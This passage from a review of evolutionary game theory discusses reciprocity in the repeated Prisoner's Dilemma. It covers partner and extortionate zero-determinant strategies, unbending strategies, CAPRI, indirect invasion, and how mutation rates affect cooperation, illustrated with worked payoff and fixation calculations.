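### Longer memory and more than two moves

Memory-one strategies leave out many plausible ways to reciprocate, such as retaliating only after two defections in a row. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied strategies that respond to the opponent's last n moves. Their definition of a partner is slightly weaker. It requires only that the strategy is nice and that no opponent can earn more than R against it, so boundary cases such as the usual Generous TFT count as partners.

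Checking every possible opponent would be impossible, but it has been proved unnecessary when a player looks only at the opponent's last n moves. The opponent then gains nothing by looking at the player's moves, and one of its best replies is always to repeat a fixed sequence. For n = 2 in the donation game, only two sequences matter: constant defection and alternating between cooperation and defection. An alternating opponent incurs the cost C once every two rounds. To keep that opponent from earning more than a cooperator, the player must cooperate with an average probability of at most 1 − C/(2B) when exactly one of the opponent's last two moves was a defection. To do the same against constant defection, the player must cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − C/B when both moves were defections.

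A player that only counts the opponent's defections over the last n rounds is a partner if each one lowers the upper limit on its probability of cooperating by C/(nB). With B = 3, C = 1 and a memory of three rounds, it can cooperate with probability up to 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. A partner with a longer memory can therefore respond more mildly to a single defection, which could easily have been an accident.

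Glynatsi and colleagues also found that as memory gets longer, partners take up more of the strategy space relative to strategies that sustain mutual defection. A randomly chosen new strategy is then more likely to be close to a partner. In their simulations, longer memory led to more cooperation, although the effect was much weaker for players that only count defections.

None of this rules out other equilibria. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, found all the symmetric equilibria among strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, for additive games with any finite number of moves. In an additive game, each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and another that depends on the opponent's. The donation game is additive, but the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not,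 because T + S is 5 and R + P is 4.

Each type of equilibrium corresponds to a set of moves that the strategy plays against copies of itself. The ordinary donation game has three such sets, and with B = 3 and C = 1 the conditions are as follows.

| Moves used against a copy | Condition for an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| only cooperation (partners) | always cooperates after cooperation, and with probability at most 2/3 after defection |
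| only defection | never cooperates after defection, and with probability at most 1/3 after cooperation |
| both (equalizers) | the probability of cooperating is exactly 1/3 higher after cooperation than after defection |

Equalizers give every opponent the same payoff. Cooperation is therefore only one of three stable possibilities, and the equilibrium conditions alone don't determine which one a population will reach.

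Lesigang and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players in a donation game with a third move, moderate cooperation, which costs half as much as full cooperation and gives the opponent 2. When the benefit of full cooperation was low, the populations mostly settled on moderate cooperation. As the benefit rose, partners replaced the moderate strategies. Equalizers remained rare because newcomers invaded them more often than they invaded any other type. At a benefit of 3.5, newcomers invaded partners and moderate equilibria about equally often, yet partners were much more common. Lesigang and colleagues attribute this to how likely a random newcomer is to be a partner.

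The switch to full cooperation did not happen as soon as it yielded higher payoffs. At a benefit of 3, two full cooperators earn 2 per round and two moderate players earn 1.5, but the moderate equilibria were still the hardest to invade.

### Whether partners arise and whether they last

One objection to the stability results is that partners may never become common, even though a population of them resists defectors. If they do become common, ALLC can replace them by drift, just as it replaces TFT in the cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC.

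The theorems do not rule out either problem. Akin showed that a partner resists every rare newcomer in a large population if no other strategy in the pool always cooperates after mutual cooperation. ALLC does, so the result does not apply to any pool that contains it. Stewart and Plotkin's robustness condition only rules out newcomers that selection favours, and ALLC can spread without selection. Akin acknowledged in a 2015 article that partners "may even be out-competed in certain circumstances".

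This view has good evidence on the first problem. Glynatsi and colleagues started their simulations with 100 unconditional defectors and introduced random newcomers one at a time, at least ten million in each run. When the cost of cooperation was half its benefit, the most successful strategy in each of their twenty runs behaved like a partner. When they varied the cost, the strength of selection and the memory length, cooperation was high only where partners were common. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found that in sufficiently large populations, extortioners can even help as a temporary step from selfish strategies to compliant ones, which never earn more than their opponents. But other strategies can subvert the compliant ones, so the population cycles.

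The strategies in these simulations were only close to being partners, because a random number between 0 and 1 is practically never exactly 1. Glynatsi and colleagues counted a strategy as a partner if it met the other conditions and cooperated at least 95% of the time after full cooperation. How often such a strategy cooperates with its own copies depends on how forgiving it is. If it cooperates with probability 0.95 after cooperation and 0.3 after defection, each copy cooperates in 86% of rounds. If the probability after defection is only 0.05, each cooperates in 50%. Forgiving strategies therefore have an advantage even when nobody makes mistakes in carrying out a move.

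In the newest reply to the problem of drift, Nowak agrees that populations typically lose cooperation when reciprocators drift towards being too lenient. His proposed remedy is a larger population in which new strategies appear more often. In his model, agents adopt a random new strategy with probability μ and otherwise compare themselves with a random role model, whom they are more likely to imitate if the role model earned more. With 100 agents and μ = 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1,000 agents and μ = 0.01, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every version he tried.

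He looked most closely at donation games in which cooperating costs almost as much as it benefits the opponent. With a cost of 95% of the benefit, 1,000 agents and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when μ was between 0.005 and 0.05. When μ was below 0.0001, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating. When μ was above 0.05, newcomers arrived too fast for selection to keep up.

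Up to a point, a higher mutation rate shortens periods of defection in populations of any size, because the reciprocators that can end them arrive sooner. It also shortened periods of cooperation in populations of 100 agents, but with 500 or 1,000 agents these periods stayed about the same or became longer. Nowak attributes this to the variety of strategies that a large population can maintain, which slows the drift towards ALLC.

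The generous strategy (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) earns 0.86 per round against ALLD, while ALLC earns nothing. If newcomers keep arriving so that ALLD players always make up 1% of everyone's opponents, ALLC earns 0.0086 less per round overall than the generous strategy. Compared with drift alone, this lowers ALLC's chance of taking over by only about 4% when N = 100 and β = 0.1, but by a factor of about 600 when N = 1,000 and β = 1. A few defectors are therefore enough to protect reciprocators from ALLC, but only if the population is large enough, or selection strong enough, for such small payoff differences to matter.

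This is a serious answer to the objection, but it drops the assumption that newcomers are rare. With 1,000 agents and μ = 0.01, about ten agents adopt a new strategy in every generation, so the population never consists of a single strategy. Chen and Fu's setting, with 100 agents and very rare newcomers, is close to the conditions in which Nowak's populations often failed to cooperate.

The answer also depends on which strategies the newcomers bring. Nowak set each of a newcomer's probabilities close to 0 a third of the time, close to 1 a third of the time, and to a random value in between the rest of the time. When he drew all values uniformly, few games reached the maximum payoff. When he allowed only values close to 0 or 1, which leaves sixteen memory-one strategies, populations of 1,000 no longer reached the maximum payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the same restriction, they did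 reach it when strategies could remember two rounds, which allows 65,536 of them.

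## The case that exploiters and defectors persist

Akin's theorem describes players who make cooperation their opponent's best reply and split the gains equally. A year earlier, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) had shown that a player can make cooperation the best reply and still keep the larger share. This result revived the idea that selection might favour exploiters. Extortion does badly in a large population. Plain defection is harder to displace, and small populations, short matches and noise all help it.

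### How one player can fix the relation between two payoffs

Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, hence the name "zero-determinant strategies". The switch-counting argument behind Akin's theorem leads to the same place. For the extortionate strategy (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), it gives

(1/9)v_CC + (1/2)v_CD = (1/3)v_DC

or, multiplied by 18, 2v_CC + 9v_CD = 6v_DC, where each v is the share of rounds with that outcome.

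With the usual payoffs, the extortioner's surplus over P is 2v_CC − v_CD + 4v_DC, and its opponent's is 2v_CC + 4v_CD − v_DC. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives −2v_CC − 9v_CD + 6v_DC, which is zero by the switching equation. The extortioner's surplus is therefore twice its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

The recipe works for any multiple χ. For each outcome, the player takes its own surplus, subtracts χ times the opponent's, and makes its chance of switching proportional to the result. This gives

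(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0)

where φ sets how readily the player switches and can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). The example has χ = 2 and φ = 1/18. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 the formula gives TFT, which enforces equal payoffs. A similar recipe lets a player fix its opponent's payoff at any value between P and R, but no player can fix its own payoff this way. A longer memory does not help the opponent escape.

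Because the two surpluses rise and fall together, an opponent can gain a point only by giving the extortioner two. If the opponent always defects, both earn 1. If it always cooperates, it earns 2.25, the most it can get, and the extortioner earns 3.5. As χ grows, the opponent's maximum falls toward 1 and the extortioner's rises toward 4.33, so a greedier extortioner gives its opponent less reason to cooperate.

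Press and Dyson simulated opponents that adjusted their strategies in small steps, each of which raised their own payoff. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, every opponent ended up at the extortioner's best outcome, where the extortioner scored 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. They also noted that an opponent who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms, as in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. But refusing only helps if the extortioner notices and is willing to change strategy.

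### Winning matches and winning selection

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, objected that a successful strategy in a population, unlike one facing a single adapting opponent, spreads and soon has to play against its own copies. For example, the strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) limits every opponent to a payoff of exactly 2 and beats WSLS by 2.45 to 2 in every match. But it also limits its own copies to 2, while two WSLS players earn 3 from each other. In the paper's model, WSLS drove it to extinction from every starting mixture, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave nearly the same result.

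They found a second weakness when they let the four probabilities mutate. A population that started with this strategy evolved to play a forgiving, mostly cooperative one, even though the original could narrowly beat that strategy without mutation. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are no longer zero-determinant, and the original tends to do badly against those that defect.

The formula for the ratio of two fixation probabilities leads to the same conclusion. Regrouping its terms, the exponent is β times

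(N/2)(b − c) + (N/2 − 1)(a − d)

Here b − c is the margin by which A beats B when they meet, and a − d is how much more A earns against its own copies than B earns against B's. In a population of two, neither agent has a copy to meet, so the second term is zero and only b − c matters. In a population of 100, the weights on the two terms are 50 and 49, so earning more against copies matters almost as much as beating the other type.

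For the extortioner against ALLC, b − c = 3.5 − 2.25 = 1.25 and a − d = 1 − 3 = −2. With five agents the sum is 3.125 − 3 = 0.125, so selection just favours the extortioner. With six it is −0.25, and with 100 it is −35.5. At β = 0.1 the ratio is then exp(−3.55), or about 0.03. The other standard opponents do at least as well against it:

| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Opponent earns from a copy | Odds of the extortioner replacing it rather than the reverse |
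|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 1 : 35 |
| WSLS | 2.25 | 1.63 | 3 | 1 : 790 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 : 18,000 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 |

The extortioner doesn't lose a single match in this table, yet selection favours it over none of the four.

Greedier extortioners, those with a higher χ, do better against ALLC. Once χ exceeds 3.5, selection favours the extortioner over ALLC in a population of any size, and when χ is very large and N = 100, the odds are about 960 to 1 in its favour. A higher χ does not help against TFT or ALLD, where the extortioner still earns a payoff of 1.

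Extortioners can also persist without taking over. In a very large population with χ = 2, a single extortioner among ALLC players earns 3.5 while the ALLC players earn 3, and a single ALLC player among extortioners earns 2.25 while the extortioners earn 1. Each type can therefore invade the other, and they balance at about 29% extortioners, where everyone averages 2.79. But an ALLD newcomer would earn 3.86 in this mixture, because defectors gain more from unconditional cooperators than extortioners do.

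### Small populations, low benefits and short matches

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated populations that could adopt any memory-one strategy. They checked whether populations spent more time near extortionate strategies than they would if payoffs had no effect. This happened only in very small populations, and with the parameters they used, the effect disappeared at about ten agents. In larger populations, strategies similar to WSLS took over and average payoffs rose.

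The same pattern holds for rivals in general. In a simulation by Murase and Baek, rivals were more common than partners when the benefit of cooperation was low, the population was small or errors were frequent. Otherwise partners were more common. Cooperation cost 1 and gave the opponent a benefit b. The baseline settings were 50 agents, b = 3 and an error rate of 0.1%. Each run introduced ten million newcomers, which cooperated with a probability that depended only on the opponent's last move and was set in steps of 0.1.

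Of the 121 available strategies, 11 are rivals whatever the benefit b, because they never cooperate after a defection. A partner has to forgive less than a fraction 1 − 1/b of defections. Seven strategies qualify as partners at b = 3, but only two at b = 1.25. TFT is both a rival and a partner. As the benefit falls, newcomers are less likely to be partners, and those that are have to be less forgiving.

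Short matches make it harder for a strategy to be a partner because the first round makes up more of the total payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ALLD earns 5 from a nice opponent in the first round and at least 1 in each later round. If matches have the same chance of stopping after every round and last two rounds or fewer on average, ALLD's earnings come to at least 3 per round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so no partner exists. TFT is a partner only when matches last more than three rounds on average.

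When matches have a fixed length and the strategies do not depend on it, selection favours TFT over ALLD in a population of 100 agents if each match lasts at least three rounds. The minimum rises to four rounds with ten agents and eight with three, while with two agents no match is long enough. A low benefit raises the minimum much more than a small population does. In a donation game with a cost of 1 and 100 agents, the minimum is three rounds at a benefit of 3, six at 1.5 and 22 at 1.1.

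ALLD can do well in ordinary settings, as long as matches are short relative to the value of cooperation. Extortion does well in a narrower range of settings, because in long matches it has no advantage over ALLD in a direct contest.

The main exception is when extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations. Extortioners then never meet their own copies, which removes their biggest disadvantage. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts that play only with their symbionts, with each species copying its own most successful members. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts ended up with extortionate strategies and more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side wins because extortion works only if it continues until the other side gives in. A side that adapted quickly would switch to ALLD as soon as its opponents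 had become cooperative, and they would stop cooperating.

### What it costs to repair mistakes

Noise also gives defectors an opportunity, because it sets off retaliation between two TFT players and cuts their average payoff from 3 to 2.25. Strategies that repair mistakes avoid most of this loss, but they must sometimes cooperate when TFT would defect, which ALLD can exploit.

Generous TFT repairs a mistake by forgiving a fraction g of defections. An accidental defection leads to an average of 1/g rounds, including the accident itself, in which exactly one player defects. The two players together earn 5 points in each of these rounds instead of 6, so on average they lose 3 points per accident when g = 1/3 and 10 when g = 1/10. Two WSLS players lose 1 point in the round of the accident and 4 in the round of mutual defection that follows, for a total of 5.

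The table gives average payoffs at 1% noise, and the odds for N = 100 and β = 0.1.

| Strategy | Earns from a copy | Earns against ALLD | ALLD earns against it | Odds of replacing ALLD rather than the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 310 : 1 |
| Generous TFT, forgiving 1/10 | 2.91 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 690 : 1 |
| Generous TFT, forgiving 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.69 | 2.36 | 3 : 1 |
| WSLS | 2.95 | 0.54 | 2.99 | 1 : 17 |

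A little forgiveness helps against ALLD because copies of a strategy that play each other recover most of what they would lose to retaliation. Raising forgiveness from 1/10 to 1/3 adds only 0.06 to the payoff between copies but gives ALLD 0.9 more per round. WSLS earns almost as much when it plays copies of itself, but it loses to ALLD because it cooperates every second round. In a donation game without noise, selection in a large population favours WSLS over ALLD only if the benefit is more than three times the cost.

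WSLS compensates by exploiting ALLC after accidents, averaging 3.97 while ALLC averages 1.52. It is about 170,000 times as likely to replace ALLC as to be replaced by it. With g = 1/3, the ratio for Generous TFT is 1.07, so Generous TFT drifts towards ALLC, although it can hold out against ALLD. WSLS resists that drift but may be unable to replace ALLD. Which weakness matters more depends on the payoffs and the other strategies in the pool.

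Strategies with longer memory can tolerate errors in other ways. A press release on idw, a German science news service, describes a strategy called cumulative reciprocity, which resembles how friends keep a general sense of whether their relationship is fair instead of counting individual favours.

### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Giving in is the best reply to an extortioner that never changes. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, asked what happens when the victim's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adapts instead. They cite experiments in which people often refused to give in because they cared about fairness, even though refusing cost them money.

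They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner's payoff against it does not depend on φ and falls whenever χ rises. To maximize its payoff, an extortioner then has to lower χ towards 1, where both players earn the same. One example is PSO Gambler, (1, 0.522, 0, 0.121). It comes from *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), in which Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, partly with particle swarm optimization. PSO Gambler also meets Akin's conditions for a partner if it opens with cooperation.

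| χ | Extortioner earns against ALLC | Extortioner earns against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extortion) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 3.08 | 2.61 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| very large | 4.33 | 1.82 | 1 |

At χ = 2, PSO Gambler's refusal to give in lowers its own payoff by 0.75 and the extortioner's by 1.5. If the extortioner never adjusts, PSO Gambler gets nothing in return for this loss. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes the extortioner's choice as winning each battle or winning the war.

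This resistance matters in a population even if the extortioner does not adapt. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, PSO Gambler is about 1,500 times as likely to replace the extortioner with χ = 2 as to be replaced by it, compared with 35 times for ALLC. PSO Gambler also has the advantage over the greediest extortioners, which easily beat ALLC.

Chen and Fu found that every zero-determinant strategy that enforces a multiple above 1 relative to a baseline higher than P is also unbending, including the generous strategies that Stewart and Plotkin studied. WSLS is unbending only if T + S < 2P, which does not hold for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In games where it does hold, extortioners can lose matches, because both players can average less than P. The extortioner's surplus over P is always χ times its opponent's, so its shortfall is then χ times as large.

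Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) later tested PSO Gambler in a spatial population in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*. They placed 100 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. At each step a random agent died and its neighbours competed to fill the place. With only ALLC and extortioners in the pool, and newcomers rare, the extortioners' share of the time approached one half as χ grew. With PSO Gambler added, the shares approached 33% for ALLC, 28% for extortioners and 39% for PSO Gambler.

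Much of the drop from 50% to 28% comes from adding a third strategy, since without selection each would have a third. The ratio of extortioners to ALLC is a fairer measure, and it falls from 1 to 0.83. The effect is real but modest, partly because Chen and colleagues used very weak selection (β = 0.001). They note that under stronger selection the strategies may coexist for so long that the calculation no longer applies. Their pool also left out ALLD, so drift from PSO Gambler to ALLC carried no risk.

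Spatial structure can work against exploiters even without an unbending strategy. According to *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014), defectors and extortioners sort themselves into growing patches, which lets cooperators prevail even when the temptation to defect is very high.

### Strategies that are partners and rivals at once

An unbending player resists extortion but can still lose matches. PSO Gambler, for example, earns 0.80 against ALLD, which earns 1.81. A strategy that is both a partner and a rival, which Murase and Baek call a friendly rival, avoids this weakness. If B is a friendly rival, no newcomer A can beat it in a match, so b − c is at most zero. A also can't earn more against its own copies than B earns against its own, so a − d is at most zero as well. Neither term in the exponent can then favor the newcomer, whether the population is small or large.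 Murase and Baek proved that when errors are very rare, no newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/N at any strength of selection.

They checked all deterministic strategies that use the last three rounds, of which there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. About seven trillion are friendly rivals, or one in 2.6 million. They singled out one that they could describe in five rules and named it CAPRI after them:

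1. Cooperate as long as both players have been cooperating.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. Punish an opponent's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then return to cooperation.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. Defect in all other cases.

Two CAPRI players need only one round of punishment after an accident. With the usual payoffs, they lose 2 points in total from the accident and the punishment, compared with 3 for Generous TFT with g = 1/3 and 5 for WSLS. If an opponent keeps defecting, the last rule applies and CAPRI stops cooperating. A memory of two rounds would not be enough for these rules, because an opponent could defect every second round and pass its defections off as mistakes. CAPRI also exploits ALLC after an error, which protects it from the drift that undermines TFT.

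When Murase and Baek added CAPRI to their simulation, it was far more common than all the other strategies across almost the whole range of benefits, population sizes and error rates, including conditions that had favoured rivals. It was less common in populations of two and when errors were extremely rare, though still more common than it would have been without selection.

This is the strongest reply to the claim that small populations and noise must favour exploiters. However, the simulation made CAPRI easy to find by giving it to one newcomer in a hundred, while all the others responded only to the opponent's last move. If newcomers drew at random from all deterministic strategies with a three-round memory, CAPRI would almost never appear, and a friendly rival of any kind would appear only once in 2.6 million draws.

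## The case that no strategy lasts and the pool decides

In a population of N friendly rivals, a single newcomer has at most a 1/N chance of taking over. But if enough harmless newcomers arrive, one eventually replaces them by luck, and the new resident strategy may be easier to exploit. Some theorists conclude that no strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lasts, and that cooperation depends mainly on which newcomers arrive and how often.

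### Why no strategy is evolutionarily stable

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does strictly better than any newcomer that is rare enough. This means that the newcomer either earns less than residents do against residents, or earns the same against residents but less than residents do against newcomers. Axelrod's case for reciprocity rested partly on an analysis in which reciprocal strategies were stable in this sense. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without randomness can be evolutionarily stable.

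Two different strategies can behave identically against the opponents they meet. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, cooperates with TFT in every round, so in a TFT population the two earn the same. Their payoffs differ once a few players use Suspicious TFT, which is TFT with an opening defection. TFT and Suspicious TFT take turns retaliating and average 2.5 each per round. Tit for Two Tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection, so it and Suspicious TFT then earn 3 each per round. If 1% of the population plays Suspicious TFT, Tit for Two Tats earns 0.005 more per round than TFT, and selection favours it. If Tit for Two Tats takes over, a player that defects every second round can average 4 against it.

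Boyd later found an exception. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a strategy without randomness can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes eventually produce every sequence, so differences between strategies show up in play. ALLD meets the condition, since defecting is always the best response to it. TFT does not, because a TFT player whose TFT partner defects by accident would do better to forgive the defection than to start a series of retaliations. Mistakes can therefore make defection stable as well as cooperation.

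### Indirect invasion

García and van Veelen's *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how a population leaves an equilibrium that no single newcomer can invade. A neutral newcomer, which earns the same as the residents, first spreads by drift. It then gives an advantage to a third strategy that could not have spread among the original residents. The paper calls this an indirect invasion and gives an example in each direction.

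Cooperation breaks down by the familiar route from TFT through ALLC to ALLD. Suppose matches last four rounds on average and have the usual payoffs. ALLD earns 2 per round against TFT, while TFT players earn 3 from each other, so ALLD can't invade a population of TFT players directly. But ALLD earns 5 per round against ALLC, so once ALLC has drifted to more than a third of the population, an ALLD newcomer earns more than the residents.

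The route out of defection starts when Suspicious TFT drifts into an ALLD population. The two strategies are neutral because everyone defects in every round. A third strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's last move. Against ALLD, it gets the sucker's payoff twice and averages 0.56. Against Suspicious TFT, it establishes mutual cooperation from the second round and averages 2.25. The residents earn 1, so the third strategy outperforms them once Suspicious TFT makes up more than 26% of the population.

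García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that when matches are long enough, every equilibrium has a neutral newcomer of this kind. Such routes out of equilibrium generally lead both to more and to less cooperation. The theorem does not cover how long a population takes to find a route, and according to the abstract of an earlier working paper, *In and Out of Equilibrium*, these routes could be rare compared with the size of the strategy space.

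To find out how often populations take these routes, García and van Veelen simulated strategies written as finite automata. An automaton is a list of states, each with a move to play and a rule for which state comes next after the opponent cooperates or defects. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or change which state follows it, so any automaton could eventually evolve from any other. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated agents would not stop the cycles, because the theorem puts no limit on how complex a strategy can be. How agents explore new strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

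André, in *Evolutionary parsimony*, doubts that neutral newcomers matter much in nature, where exact neutrality is "a degenerate case unlikely to occur in biological systems". In his model, the most probable newcomer with a strict advantage always takes over first. A strategy that cooperates only in certain rounds, for example, must track the round number. Even if it could invade, a simpler strategy that ignores the round number could invade just as well and would probably arise earlier. If the population starts out not cooperating, this rules out nearly all the equilibria of the repeated game and leaves only full reciprocity and no reciprocity. The argument doesn't determine which of these two the population reaches.

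### Chen and Fu's simulation

Exact neutrality is common among published strategies that never make mistakes. Chen and Fu compared every pair of their 110 strategies and sorted the pairs by which strategy earns more against each of the two types. The examples in the table use long-run averages with the usual payoffs.

| Contest | What happens | Share of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | one strategy earns more against both types | 43% | ALLD and ALLC |
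| Bistability | each strategy has the advantage when it is common | 23% | ALLD and Generous TFT forgiving 1/4 |
| Coexistence | each strategy has the advantage when it is rare | 9% | ALLC and the extortioner with χ = 2 |
| Neutrality | both strategies always earn the same | 24% | ALLC and TFT |

A few other pairs fit none of these types. About 1,400 pairs are neutral. Any two nice strategies form a neutral pair, since they always cooperate with each other. Chen and Fu see neutrality between good strategies as an "escape hatch" that sustains cooperation, because it lets a population change strategy without passing through defection. But neutrality also lets a population drift from TFT to ALLC, which defectors can then invade.

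Good strategies were collectively the most abundant in the smaller pool of 25 strategies, which contains three that ignore the past and 22 memory-one strategies, including TFT, WSLS and some zero-determinant strategies. Chen and Fu calculated the stationary abundances for N = 100 and β = 0.1, with very rare newcomers and no mistakes. As with the pool of ALLC, TFT and ALLD, the result partly reflects how many good strategies the pool contains.

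### Catalysts and bridges

Chen and Fu also compared the results with and without particular strategies. A catalyst is a strategy whose presence in the pool makes good strategies more abundant or bad ones less abundant. A bridge is a single transition with the same effect, in which a population switches from one strategy to another. They looked too for strategies and transitions with high betweenness centrality, which lie on many of the shortest routes between other strategies. The search covered only ugly strategies and the transitions to and from them. Win-Shift, Lose-Stay was the most important catalyst, followed by the extortioner with χ = 2 and then Alternator, which cooperates and defects in turn.

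An exploitative strategy such as the extortioner can help cooperators. If the pool contains only ALLD and ALLC, the population practically never leaves ALLD. But ALLD and the extortioner each earn 1 against either strategy, so selection favors neither, and a single extortioner takes over an ALLD population with probability 1/100. ALLC displaces extortioners much more easily than it displaces ALLD. A single ALLC player earns 2.25 against extortioners, while they earn 1 against each other, and it takes over with probability 0.09. Adding the extortioner to the pool therefore raises the share of time the population spends at ALLC from almost nothing to 4.4%. The share stays small because ALLD soon replaces ALLC again.

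A catalyst matters less when the pool already contains a strategy that is good at moving the population out of defection. The next table shows the results of adding each of the three to the first section's pool of ALLD, TFT and ALLC, with N = 100 and β = 0.1.

| Pool | Good strategies | ALLD | Added strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT and ALLC | 79.4% | 20.6% | – |
| with Win-Shift, Lose-Stay | 84.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% |
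| with the extortioner | 79.6% | 18.9% | 1.5% |
| with Alternator | 78.8% | 19.2% | 2.0% |

The order matches Chen and Fu's ranking, but only Win-Shift, Lose-Stay makes much difference. Without TFT in the pool, the extortioner would be the better catalyst, because Win-Shift, Lose-Stay would raise ALLC's share to only 0.8%.

Win-Shift, Lose-Stay helps by diverting the population from ALLD. It takes over an ALLC population with probability 0.07, compared with 0.18 for ALLD, so more than a quarter of the transitions out of ALLC now lead to it. TFT and Win-Shift, Lose-Stay settle into a three-round cycle in which each exploits the other once and both cooperate once, so each earns an average of 2.67 per round, while two Win-Shift, Lose-Stay players earn only 1 from each other. A single TFT newcomer therefore takes over a Win-Shift, Lose-Stay population with probability 0.14, four times its chance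 in an ALLD population.

The paper is inconsistent about which bridge is most important. Its results section identifies the transition from ALLC to Win-Shift, Lose-Stay in most of the cases examined, but its conclusion gives the transition from ALLD to Win-Shift, Lose-Stay as the example. Both transitions help good strategies in the four-strategy pool, where blocking the one from ALLC lowers their share from 84.5% to 82.1% and blocking the one from ALLD lowers it to 82.3%.

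Because Chen and Fu searched only among ugly strategies, their ranking does not show that ugly strategies matter more than good ones. In the three-strategy pool, removing TFT would leave the population at ALLD almost permanently, and removing ALLC would leave it at TFT more than 99.9% of the time. Either removal would have a far greater effect than adding any of the three catalysts.

The figures for Win-Shift, Lose-Stay also assume that it opens with defection. If it opens with cooperation against ALLD, it keeps cooperating after each loss and earns nothing for the rest of the match. This removes the transition from ALLD, and adding the strategy then raises the share of good strategies only to 80.0%.

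Even rare mistakes, which Chen and Fu leave to later work, have a similar effect. In a long match against ALLD, mistakes keep switching Win-Shift, Lose-Stay between cooperation and defection, so it earns an average of about 0.5 per round while ALLD earns about 3. ALLD is then more than 250,000 times as likely to replace Win-Shift, Lose-Stay as to be replaced by it.

Chen and Fu also warn that a fixation probability does not measure how long a takeover takes. When two strategies coexist, selection keeps pulling the population back to a mixture, and the time until one of them takes over can grow exponentially. For example, ALLC and the extortioner balance at about 70 ALLC players in a population of 100. To take over, ALLC must gain the last 30 places against selection. The combined odds of those steps are about 1 to 2 at β = 0.1, but about 1 to 1,900 at β = 1. Under strong selection, new strategies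 would probably arrive before either one took over, so the population would rarely complete the route through the extortioner. Chen and Fu add that a third strategy sometimes takes over such a mixture quickly, so a catalyst might work without ever taking over the population itself.

### How often newcomers arrive

All these calculations assume that newcomers are very rare. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point out that in experiments people try new strategies far too often for this assumption to hold. They simulated repeated donation games with mutation rates from almost zero to 1, where every agent picks its strategy at random.

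With 100 agents and strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, agents cooperated most when they adopted a random strategy in roughly 1% to 3% of updates. For memory-one strategies, the best range was about 3% to 5%. When such mutations were extremely rare, cooperation was low if cooperating meant giving up more than half of what the opponent gained. With a mutation rate of 1%, cooperation was often substantial even when cooperators gave up more than that.

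More mutation does not always increase cooperation. Tkadlec and colleagues describe a "valley" and a "hump" in cooperation as mutation becomes rarer. If all agents choose at random among strategies that respond to the last move, they cooperate half the time. When selection has a little influence, cooperation falls towards zero, because ALLD does best against a random mixture of opponents. As mutation becomes rarer still, cooperation rises steeply, then falls again when mutation is very rare.

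A pool of just ALLD, ALLC and a Generous TFT that forgives 10% of defections is enough to produce both the valley and the hump in cooperation. The cost of cooperating was 70% of the benefit. At mutation rates below about 0.4%, nearly everyone played ALLD nearly all the time. At rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most agents played Generous TFT and about 90% of moves were cooperative.

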